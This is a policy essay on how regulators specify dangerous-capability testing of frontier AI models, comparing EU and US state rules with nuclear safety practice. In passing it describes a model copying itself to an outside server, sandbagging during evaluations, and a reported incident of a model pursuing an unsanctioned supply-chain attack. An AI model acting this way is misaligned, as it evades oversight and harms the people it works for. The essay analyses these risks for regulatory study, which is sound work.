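# Prescribed Threat Scenarios and Open-Ended Evaluation in the Regulation of Frontier AI

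## Two ways to test a frontier model for danger

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments worry that such a model could help someone build a weapon or break into vital computer systems, or could do damage while acting on its own, and some now expect developers to test for these dangers before release. Regulators must decide how much of this testing to specify. They can prescribe threat scenarios, which are specific sequences of events that every developer must test against, or require open-ended evaluation, which is a search for dangers without a fixed list.

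Take an invented model, Heron, which its developer wants to release in the spring. Under a prescriptive rule, the developer receives three scenarios from the regulator:

- A person with no laboratory training tries to produce a particular toxin.
- A programmer at a water company tries to spread from his own desk through the company's network and shut down the pumps.
- Heron, working as a software agent inside its developer's offices, tries to copy itself to an outside server.

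The rule specifies the tasks that represent each scenario, the number of attempts and the format of the report, so the regulator can compare Heron's report with a competitor's item by item.

Under an open-ended rule, the developer gives a team of outside testers six weeks with a version of Heron that does not refuse requests, and asks them to report what they find. They might spend two weeks on chemistry, find nothing, and then notice that Heron is alarmingly good at talking help-desk staff into resetting passwords. Their report has no set format and covers what they tried, what happened and what they did not get to. A competitor's testers would have tried other things.

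### The terms, with a filing cabinet

A **threat model** is a general account of who or what could cause harm with or through an AI model, and how. For example, people who know nothing about locks might use the model to break into other people's property. A **threat scenario** is a concrete instance of a threat model that specifies the actor, target, steps and harm. For the threat model above, an office temp who has never picked a lock might photograph the boss's locked filing cabinet, follow the model's instructions for opening it during lunch, and read everyone's salary.

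Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, make the same distinction for cybersecurity, though they call the concrete version a risk scenario. In one of their threat models, AI gives cybersecurity experts capabilities that only states have had so far. In a matching scenario, a single expert builds malware comparable to Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and uses it to attack a nuclear reactor out of personal resentment.

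The details of a threat scenario determine what an evaluation should measure. Gekker and colleagues work through the case of an official who must decide whether to allow a model's release, and who fears that software developers without security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned with one country over the coming year, so if that country has no nuclear plants, the evaluation needs no nuclear scenario. The official then narrows the worry to insiders, people who already work at the infrastructure. The evaluation can now focus on the ability to move from one machine to others inside the network, leaving out general programming skill, which insiders already have, and scouting the target from outside. The official can then set a threshold: the model writes code that does this and causes damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. If the official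 had feared outsiders instead, the evaluation would have included scouting, so a model could appear safe on the insider test and still greatly help an outsider.

A **prescribed scenario** is a specific threat that a regulator's rules require every developer to assess, such as a model helping someone get into a locked filing cabinet. In an **open-ended evaluation**, the testers would instead get the model and free access to the office for two weeks, without being told about the cabinet. They may well open it without touching the lock, for example by having the model draft a polite email that persuades the caretaker to hand over the key. Red-teaming, in which a dedicated team looks for a model's weak points, is open-ended only if the team may choose what to look for. A red team told to extract toxin recipes can choose its methods, but someone else has chosen the scenario.

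Testers can't have people make real weapons, so they use a **proxy task**, a safe and measurable substitute. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task. They want researchers to show first that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks, and give an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example of an acceptable threshold. That threshold is modest, since a proxy just above it leaves nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

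**Uplift** is the increase in a person's chance of success that access to the model brings, against a stated baseline. Give the practice lock to forty beginners, of whom twenty have ordinary web search and twenty have web search and the model. If two succeed with search alone and six with the model, the chance has gone from 10% to 30%. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

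where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H that of people without it. Here U is 3. It would also be 3 if the chance had gone from one in a thousand to three in a thousand, so the ratio needs the baseline printed next to it. When nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and U runs off to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag that the model has made the impossible possible. In a trial of this size one lucky beginner could raise that flag.

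The result depends heavily on what the people without the model are allowed to use. Vaccaro and colleagues insist on search engines and other everyday resources, because any model would look dangerous next to a baseline group that had nothing. They also want the model tested alone, to catch cases where the person merely passes on its answer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Non-experts plan an attack within a set scenario, and one group works without the model on the first day and with it on the second. Graders then score each step of the plans. A result over the threshold means that for at least one stage the model gave meaningful help beyond what public resources offer.

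**Elicitation** is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. For the practice lock, it means letting the model see photographs, consult a locksmith's manual and try again after a failure, rather than asking one question and recording the answer. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists state-of-the-art elicitation among the elements of a developer's safety framework because weak elicitation underestimates the model. It is harder to say how much effort is enough. One developer's policy ties it to the resources of the people the developer is guarding against, and mentions training the model further on the task and connecting it to the most helpful tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of such policies, gives that passage 75% and criticizes the developer for not specifying what resources it assumes those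 people have.

"Benchmark" is the term most likely to cause confusion, because it has two meanings in this field. AI researchers use it for a scored set of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a standardised test or metric for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Fifty practice locks with a point for each would qualify, as does WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Regulators in older industries use the word for a reference case that every firm has to show it can handle, such as the design-basis accidents of nuclear safety. The temp with the lunch hour is a benchmark in this second sense, though it has no score until somebody builds a test around it. WMDP is not, because it specifies no actor, target or harm. A statute that told developers to "report results against the benchmarks" could mean either, and a developer could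 satisfy one reading while ignoring the other. The term "prescribed scenario" avoids this ambiguity.

### Capability, tendency and risk

Capability is whether the model can explain how to open a locked cabinet of salary records. Tendency, often called propensity in the literature, is whether it does so when a stranger asks, or opens the cabinet unasked while tidying the office files. Risk is how often salaries get read in offices across the country and how much harm that does. No test of the model can measure risk, because it depends on how many temps would look at the records and how good the locks are.

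To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose the lock trial correctly finds that the model raises a beginner's chance of opening the cabinet from 10% to 30%. The model then accounts for 200 extra open cabinets a year if a thousand beginners try, but only two if ten try, and the trial result is the same in both cases. The model may also change how many people try, since someone who would have given up at the sight of a lock now has help, and the trial misses that too. An uplift study comes closer to measuring risk than a quiz does because it involves people, but it still measures the capability of a person and a model together.

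The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has developers evaluate a model's capabilities and propensities in one step and estimate the probability and severity of harm in another. The steps are separate because the estimate depends on facts about the world that testing cannot provide.

Capability and tendency are hard to distinguish. If Heron fails at the practice lock, it may lack the ability or it may be holding back. Vaccaro and colleagues list holding back, known as sandbagging, among the weaknesses of fixed tests, because a model that underperforms or refuses during an evaluation may show stronger abilities after release.

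A regulator also has to say which kind of risk it wants the test to assess. Gekker and colleagues distinguish absolute risk, which comes directly from the system, from marginal risk, the increase over what other technology and public information already allow. Residual risk is what remains as long as nobody gets past the safeguards. Each needs its own test. Evaluators who spent six weeks with a version of Heron that never refuses would learn little about residual risk, and if they had the release version instead, they might learn little about absolute or marginal risk.

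### Who decides, and how fixed the test is

Either the regulator or the developer can decide what a test covers, and either can make the test more or less fixed. The two approaches therefore don't divide neatly into regulators writing lists and companies asking for freedom.

| | Fixed test | Open search |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator decides** | Names the water-company scenario, the tasks and the reporting form | Orders six weeks of outside testing and a report on whatever turns up |
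| **Developer decides** | Writes its own scenarios and runs the same tasks on every release | Lets its own staff explore each new model without a brief |

All four combinations can work, and a rule can mix them. The European Commission's code leaves developers to write the scenarios and also requires open-ended testing. A developer that writes its own fixed scenarios can compare this year's model with last year's, but nobody can compare its results with those of a rival that wrote different scenarios. A regulator that orders an open search can enforce only the inputs, such as the number of weeks, the testers' access to the model and their qualifications, since it can hardly fine a company because the testers failed to find something.

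Regulators can specify a test in more or less detail. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a system of regulatory approval, describes a spectrum from high-level objectives to specific benchmark results and advises regulators to choose their position on it carefully. In the terms above, a regulator can name a threat model and leave the scenarios to the developer, name the scenario and leave the tasks, fix the tasks as well, or also set a **pass criterion**, the result, chosen beforehand, that decides whether a model has passed.

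*From Principles to Rules* (2024) favors fairly abstract requirements for the time being, because developers had only recently begun to apply evaluations and red-teaming to the risks of frontier models, and a detailed requirement might soon be obsolete. Developers gain experience every year, which weakens part of this argument, but detailed requirements might still become obsolete soon as long as the models keep changing quickly.

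### The 2023 proposal, and what each side hopes for

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and full statement of the idea that dangerous-capability evaluation should be a legal duty. The white paper's 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes, a law firm, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They did not think the models of 2023 could yet cause severe harm on the scale they had in mind. But they worried that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, so they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might have them.

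The paper proposed that developers assess each frontier model, during training and immediately after it, for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would check the work. The results would determine whether and how the developer could release the model. A supervisory authority with the power to punish developers would enforce the rules, or developers would need a licence. A capability would count as dangerous only if access to it significantly raised the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model. This is the idea of uplift, though the paper did not use that term. The paper also warned that rules made too early could become hard to change.

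Both approaches appear in Anderljung and colleagues' paper, a few pages apart. They wanted evaluations to become standardised and objective, "relying as little as possible on an evaluator's judgment or discretion". They also wanted outside testers to have the time and access to explore different threat models, and said this work requires creativity and judgment. It is hard to make a single test both standardised and open-ended in this way.

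People who favour a list of prescribed scenarios mainly want results that a regulator can compare. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to watch for dangerous uplift, but companies use different tasks, criteria and ways of reporting, so their findings can't be compared. A common scenario with common tasks would solve that problem. It would also make the rule easier to enforce, provided the threshold is settled early. Gekker and colleagues want experts to debate the threshold while they design the test, because a dispute after the results are in does far more damage.

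People who favour a search argue from the wide range of things these models do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. A list drawn up for Heron would have had to include help-desk staff, and it is not obvious that anyone would have thought of them.

A list's usefulness therefore depends on its **coverage**, the share of the total risk that its scenarios account for. If the toxin, the water company and the escape to an outside server make up nine tenths of the danger from Heron, comparable figures on them are very useful and a search will add little. If they make up a third, the regulator has precise figures on them but none on most of the danger. Nobody can work out the coverage by studying the list, because it leaves out the scenarios its writers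 did not think of.

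## What current laws and codes ask developers to test

A rule about testing can be specific at four levels: the category of risk, such as cyberattacks; the scenario, such as the programmer at the water company; the test, including the simulated network and the number of attempts; and the pass criterion, such as that Heron must reach the pumps in no more than 5 of 100 attempts. Prescribing a test also determines the scenario, but a regulator can set a pass criterion without prescribing a test. For example, it could forbid the release of any model that more than doubles a beginner's chance of making the toxin, and leave the developer to work out how to measure that.

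By late 2026 governments had mostly stopped at the first level. The European Commission's code of practice, California's SB 53 (2025) and the newer laws of New York and Illinois all name kinds of risk that developers must address, but none prescribes a scenario. Developers also choose the tests and decide which results would be unacceptable, though the European code limits both choices.

| Level | European code | California's SB 53 |
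|---|---|---|
| **Category of risk** | Four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies | Three named kinds of model behavior, above a set scale of harm |
| **Scenario** | Developer writes scenarios for every risk | No requirement |
| **Test** | Developer chooses; must be state of the art and include open-ended testing | Developer describes its own approach |
| **Pass criterion** | Developer sets measurable tiers | Developer sets thresholds |

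Regulators already use a fixed list, but its entries are as broad as "cyber offence", so two developers can address that entry with quite different tests.

### The European code

The code's safety chapter covers the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who work through a series of steps before each release. They start from four risks that are on the list whatever the model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
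- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

The developer must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In doing so, it must consider past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information sent by the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models.

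The developer then writes scenarios for each risk. Measure 2.2, the one-sentence provision on scenarios, requires them to be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. The glossary defines a scenario only as one in which the risk might materialise, so a paragraph with no particular actor or target might meet the requirement.

This looseness matters because later steps depend on the scenarios. When testers try to bring out the model's full ability, they must at least match the skills of the misuse actors in the scenario. Suppose Heron's developer writes its toxin scenario around someone with no laboratory training. Under this rule, its testers need only match that person's skill at getting answers out of Heron. If a competitor writes its scenario around a disgruntled chemist with a programmer friend, its testers must meet a higher standard. The code reduces this problem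 by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation in every case, but a developer short of time still has a reason to choose the less skilled actor.

Measure 3.2 covers evaluations. Developers can choose methods that suit the model and the risk, from question sets to uplift studies with human participants. They must do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behavior, the limits of the model's capabilities and emergent properties. The code also sets standards for the testers' time and access.

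Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing only for risks the developer has already identified, since the testing's stated purpose is to improve the understanding of "the systemic risk". If Heron's testers are working on cyber offence and notice that it is good at persuading help-desk staff to reset passwords, they have found the kind of thing the measure is meant to uncover. The measure would not have obliged anyone to look for this ability if it had fallen outside the risks on the developer's list.

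After the tests, the developer uses the scenarios to model how harm could occur. It then estimates the probability and severity of that harm in almost any format, such as a one-word score like "moderate" or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Heron's developer could report a moderate cyber risk while its competitor reported a 1–3% chance of €500 million in damage. Both would have complied, but the AI Office could not tell from the two estimates which model was more dangerous.

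The developer also sets the pass criterion. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria. The tiers are part of a written framework, which must be final within four weeks of the developer's notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The developer can revise the framework later if it records what changed and why. It could therefore move a tier after seeing a result, which Gekker and colleagues wanted to avoid.

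The closest thing in the code to a pass criterion set by a regulator is an exemption from independent external evaluation. A developer can skip that evaluation for a given risk if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model qualifies if it scores at most negligibly higher on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, the developer foresees no materially different scenario, and nothing else suggests that it is riskier. The developer still picks the benchmarks, but the comparison has a definite form and answer. The exemption won't help new flagship models much, since developers build them to beat earlier scores.

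### How a voluntary code binds

Signing the code is optional, but the EU's AI Act, whose requirements the code spells out, is binding. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by METR, the Act's safety requirements apply to every company that used at least 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta declined, so it must show that it meets the Act by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies that don't sign compare their own measures with those in an approved code (a gap analysis), and warns that they may get more requests for information and model access.

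Signatories have had to follow the code since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

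These fines are for breaches of the Act. To fine a developer for thin scenarios, the Commission would presumably have to argue that it had failed to assess its systemic risks properly. Much of the case would then depend on what counts as "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose of the assessment. A developer with good lawyers could dispute at length how that definition applies.

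### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 puts most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They have to manage "catastrophic risk", and the definition of that term does the work of the European list. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

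- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

Whether Heron's three scenarios are covered depends on this wording. The toxin counts only if Heron's help is expert-level and more than 50 people could be harmed at once, so a poison suited to one household would not count. The cyberattack clause does not seem to apply if the programmer at the water company directs the attack himself and uses Heron as an assistant, because a human is supervising throughout. It might apply if he tells Heron to shut down the pumps and goes home. The European code covers his scenario either way, because its category of cyber offence includes making attacks easier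 for malicious people. Heron's escape to an outside server fits the third Californian item if it could lead to deaths or damage on the required scale. The Californian list has no item for harmful manipulation, although a model that defrauded people by itself could fall under theft.

The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form without an AI model. This legal exclusion resembles the baseline in an uplift study.

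Within these limits, the developer decides nearly everything. It must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, and manages the risks of using its models internally. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, and developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

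Under SB 53, the developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. The report summarizes the risk assessments and their results, and describes the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used none could presumably say so. In the law's opening findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but although the law makes reporting mandatory, it standardizes little beyond the headings.

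As Kodama and Chen explain, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that only just counts as large, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Enforcing frameworks this way puts more legal risk on careful companies that make specific promises. If Heron's developer promises forty attempts at each task, a report with thirty is a clear violation, whereas a promise of "robust testing" leaves hardly anything to violate. A company that weakens its framework has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which at least makes the change visible.

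New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as close to the Californian law, but with more detailed frameworks and a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days for reporting an incident. More detailed frameworks should contain more promises that someone can check, though developers still decide what to promise.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of developers' safety practices. The audits begin in 2028, with full reports going to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and redacted summaries to the public. Auditors check whether a developer complied with its own framework, so they can catch it skipping a test it had promised, but it could still get a clean audit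 if the framework never included the right test.

The state laws follow an approach called "trust but verify", a name that comes from the governor's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine how California can make this approach work a year after SB 53 passed. In their view, the law responds to a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence, which later laws can draw on.

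Their account suggests that much of the law's effect is still undecided. They say California has yet to choose how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports. They want the state to build its capacity for evaluation and assessment, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. "Verify" is therefore still largely a plan. The evidence from this arrangement will also be hard to combine if every company tests different things, which weakens the case for waiting for it.

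### What developers do without a prescribed test

The laws largely follow what companies were already doing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies. Each policy in METR's original 2024 review used capability thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. Automated AI research is missing from the list of risks in California's SB 53, though the European code includes it under loss of control. SB 53 provides for an annual review of the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers, but it doesn't assign anyone to review the list of risks.

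According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI endorsed SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to meet the requirements of all three states. The endorsement is probably better evidence of the value of having one standard across the country than of the strictness of the tests, since SB 315 leaves the tests to OpenAI. A federal executive order has set up a voluntary regime for frontier models, but the government has not published a testing framework for it.

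Developers still do most testing in-house. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review, and that Google DeepMind uses automated assessments and specialist red teams. In November 2026 Anthropic criticized the common practice of testing a model with single prompts and counting its refusals. A model may refuse at first but comply later in the conversation, so Anthropic wants tests that cover the whole conversation. Technology companies have also called for independent assessments and more government oversight to establish common safety standards.

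Britain has no law of this kind. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and in October 2026 it published a statement called *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which it has no power to enforce. AISI can also lose access to models. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes AISI testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, weeks after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In September, AISI had written that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Without assured access to a model, AISI can hardly insist on a particular test.

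### How much a rule should fix

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues favor abstract requirements for now but also explain the advantages of specific rules. Specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named evaluation protocol, give companies certainty and are cheaper to enforce, though they encourage box-ticking. Principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" suit a regulator that does not yet know which behavior would best serve its aim. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and third parties to monitor compliance closely, and they expect requirements to become more specific over time.

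Equal treatment is a good argument for prescribing at least the scenario. When developers write their own scenarios, the least imaginative developer faces the easiest evaluation, and the European rule that ties elicitation to the scenario makes it easier still. A shared scenario would remove that advantage, but the regulator would also have to prescribe the test itself to make the results comparable. Otherwise, one developer might build a simulated water company with a single unprotected server while another builds a realistic network.

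Comparability may not matter enough to justify standard tests while there are few developers. The chairs who led the drafting of the European chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and a competent office can read that many reports closely and ask why one developer left out something that its rivals all tested. But Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above the American compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and the chairs worry about a similar increase in Europe, where the threshold is lower. Reading that many individually designed assessments closely would be very expensive, which would make standard tests more attractive even if they were no better at finding danger.

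Prescription also makes a breach easy to prove. If the rule requires the water-company scenario and Heron's report lacks it, the developer has broken the rule. By contrast, California has to show that a company broke a promise in a document it wrote itself, and the European Commission has to show that the company's testing was inadequate. But a clear rule also protects the developer. A company that has run the three required tests can say it did what the law required, even if its own staff were worried about something else. A general duty to look for other risks, like the one in the European code, weakens that defense.

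Developers know their models best, and Singer and colleagues give this as a reason for letting them design their own risk management. It is a good reason to let developers design the tests, because details such as tools and prompting greatly affect the results, but a weaker reason to let them choose the scenarios. A scenario includes an actor and a target, and a developer has no special insight into which groups are trying to make toxins or how well water companies protect their pumps. Intelligence agencies and utility regulators may know far more. The European Commission's code seems to reflect this, since it lists proxy evaluations for classified materials among the possible methods.

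Discretion also lets testing change faster. Anthropic, for example, has criticised single-prompt tests for missing an important danger. If a legislature had written such tests into law in 2025, developers would still have to run them. Broad categories have held up better. In October 2026 AISI examined an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Scenarios drafted in 2025 could easily have omitted such an attack, but "cyber offence" and "loss of control" both cover it. This is evidence against writing detailed tests into statutes, which are slow to amend, but weaker evidence against a list of scenarios that an agency could revise every few months.

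Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and concede that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if these fail. One is that many safety practices are still at an early stage. Categories and thresholds are now fairly standard across companies, but testing methods are still changing, so this assumption is now a better argument for letting developers choose their tests than for letting them decide everything. Another is that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, which seems a safe assumption for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

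The chapter also assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This approach requires someone to make that judgment, which is harder to reconcile with the American laws. In Europe, the AI Office receives a report justifying each release and can investigate. California's officials receive summaries and incident reports, and the state can penalize false statements and broken promises, but SB 53 gives no office the task of deciding whether a framework is good enough. The auditors in Illinois don't have that task either. These states have adopted the flexibility the chapter recommends without most of the supervision that was meant to accompany it.

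European rules provide for supervision, but the AI Office may lack the staff to carry it out. In a statement accompanying the final code, its chairs asked for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also complained that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". An office with these gaps would struggle both to judge a clever developer's scenarios and to write good ones itself. But it could write a few common scenarios once and use them for every developer, whereas it would have to judge each developer's own scenarios separately.

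Developers' discretion is hardest to defend for the pass criterion. How much risk the public should bear is not a technical question, and the developer deciding it has a financial interest in releasing the model. But a regulator can't just prohibit models from succeeding in more than 5% of attempts, because a 5% success rate on an easy simulated network indicates less capability than the same rate on a hard one. A common limit requires either a common test or a measure, such as uplift, that every developer calculates against the same baseline.

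As a smaller step, the Commission could have the AI Office send every signatory the water-company scenario, which would not require amending the code. Developers must already take account of relevant information from the office when they identify and model risks, so Heron's developer would have to consider the scenario, though it could still decide to test something else.

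## How nuclear, banking and insurance regulators prescribe scenarios

Regulators in older industries prescribe far more than the AI laws do. Nuclear regulators name an accident, tell the operator what to assume about it and set a maximum fuel temperature. Bank supervisors test large banks against the same hypothetical recession, and the US Treasury has asked insurers what they would lose if a particular car bomb exploded on a particular street corner. Some of these methods are decades old, and their failures are well documented.

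### The largest pipe breaks

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides which accidents a reactor must be able to withstand without losing the systems that protect public health and safety. It calls these assumed accidents **design-basis accidents** (NRC, *Design-basis accident*). *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, recounts that early designers spoke of "maximum credible accidents". They considered a loss of outside electricity credible, but not a meteor strike, though one was possible. Engineers drew this line by judgment because they had no reliable way to calculate how likely a disaster was.

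A break in a pipe that carries cooling water is a typical design-basis accident. American regulations cover it in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (the eCFR is the online federal code). The analysis has five steps:

1. The regulator names the event. The rule covers breaks of any size up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling system, with water escaping from both ends.
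2. The operator makes pessimistic assumptions. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, advises in its guide to this kind of analysis that the accident should start at a bad moment, under the worst conditions expected during the plant's lifetime. The operator can leave out combinations that are physically impossible.
3. The operator assumes one further failure in the safety systems, such as a pump that doesn't start, and has to pick the failure that does the most damage.
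4. The operator calculates what happens and compares it with fixed criteria. The metal tubes around the fuel must not get hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) or oxidize through more than 17% of their thickness. There are also limits on hydrogen and requirements that the core stay coolable and the cooling continue for as long as necessary.
5. The design passes or fails. A calculated peak of 2,190 °F passes and 2,210 °F fails, however unlikely the break.

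Operators simulate the pipe break with a computer model, so the NRC regulates the method as well as the result. Operators must compare the model with experiments and allow for its uncertainty. If an operator discovers an error that changes the peak temperature by more than 50 °F, it must tell the NRC within 30 days.

The operator must still calculate the effects of enough breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to be confident that it has found the worst. The IAEA also wants each plant to have its own list of initiating events, drawn up using systematic methods, operating experience and the lists of similar plants. An AI regulator could similarly prescribe an attack by a water company's programmer on the company's pumps, and require Heron's developer to find the most dangerous version.

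However, the IAEA warns that pessimistic assumptions may cancel each other out or hide important effects, and it now recommends pessimism throughout the analysis only where knowledge is limited. Heron's testers could hide an important effect in the same way if they assumed that the programmer already had the administrator's password. The scenario would look harsher, but they would not discover that Heron could have talked the help desk into giving him the password.

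### What Three Mile Island added

**Probabilistic safety analysis** aims for realistic estimates instead of pessimistic ones, and tries to cover every important sequence of failures. Analysts start from an event, such as a loss of power, and draw a tree that branches each time a safety system works or fails. They then trace each system's failure back to its causes, estimate how often those causes occur and combine the probabilities. A complex analysis may cover thousands of sequences, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI. The analysis produces estimates such as the yearly probability that the core will be damaged, that radioactive material will escape from the containment building, and that people nearby will be harmed.

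The chance that backup systems fail together is easy to underestimate. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Bartel describes an estimate from the mid-1960s that put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator at the time, recognized that the figures were far too optimistic and traced the problem to common-cause failures.

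The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first analysis of this kind to cover whole plants. More than 50 people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT. They found that small breaks in the cooling system mattered much more than people had thought, and that the large breaks designers had concentrated on mattered less. When a large pipe breaks, the pressure drops and automatic low-pressure pumps can flood the core. When a small one breaks, the pressure stays high, so the plant needs high-pressure pumps, which deliver less water, and operators have more to do.

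A panel under the physicist Hal Lewis reviewed the study in 1978. It praised the method but found that the study had underestimated its uncertainties, given too little attention to fires, earthquakes and human error, and claimed too much in its summary. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant.

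The accident began when pumps failed in the plant's secondary cooling system. The backup pumps didn't work because of an unauthorized maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened to let out steam, as it should, but then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. The operators misread what was happening and shut down pumps that the reactor needed. An analysis that assumes a pipe break and one equipment failure would have been unlikely to produce this sequence.

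The Reactor Safety Study hadn't predicted the Three Mile Island accident either. It examined a different reactor design and included no sequence in which operators turned off necessary pumps because they misread an instrument. But it had identified small breaks as a way to damage the core, and it correctly predicted that the containment building would hold back most of the radioactive material even in a severe accident. The study pointed regulators to the right kind of accident, which was more useful than a precise probability would have been.

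Three Mile Island also undermined an assumption behind short lists of severe accidents. Touzet and colleagues explain that a plant that survives the worst case is expected to cope with milder ones. But a small break calls for different equipment and decisions from a large one. The current American rule covers breaks of every size, so the problem wasn't necessarily the rule's wording, but designers had put most of their effort into the case that looked worst.

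Afterwards the NRC worked on small breaks through reliability studies, new emergency procedures and more operator training, in a program described in its *Task II.K*. It kept the fixed list, but in 1995 it decided to use probabilistic analysis more widely to complement the older method. A newer licensing framework covers events outside the design basis in a separate provision, eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*.

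The NRC had good reasons to keep both fixed requirements and probabilistic analysis. An operator can argue for months about whether a probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, whereas a limit of 2,200 °F leaves less room for argument. Probabilistic analysis can show which accidents the fixed list has neglected. But the NRC also kept both partly out of inertia, since, as Bartel notes, it can't quickly replace regulations that rest on fixed requirements. It can also be slow to act on dangers that the analysis finds. The 1975 study identified a complete loss of electricity at a plant as an important danger, but the NRC didn't issue a rule on it until 1988.

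### Specifying an attacker

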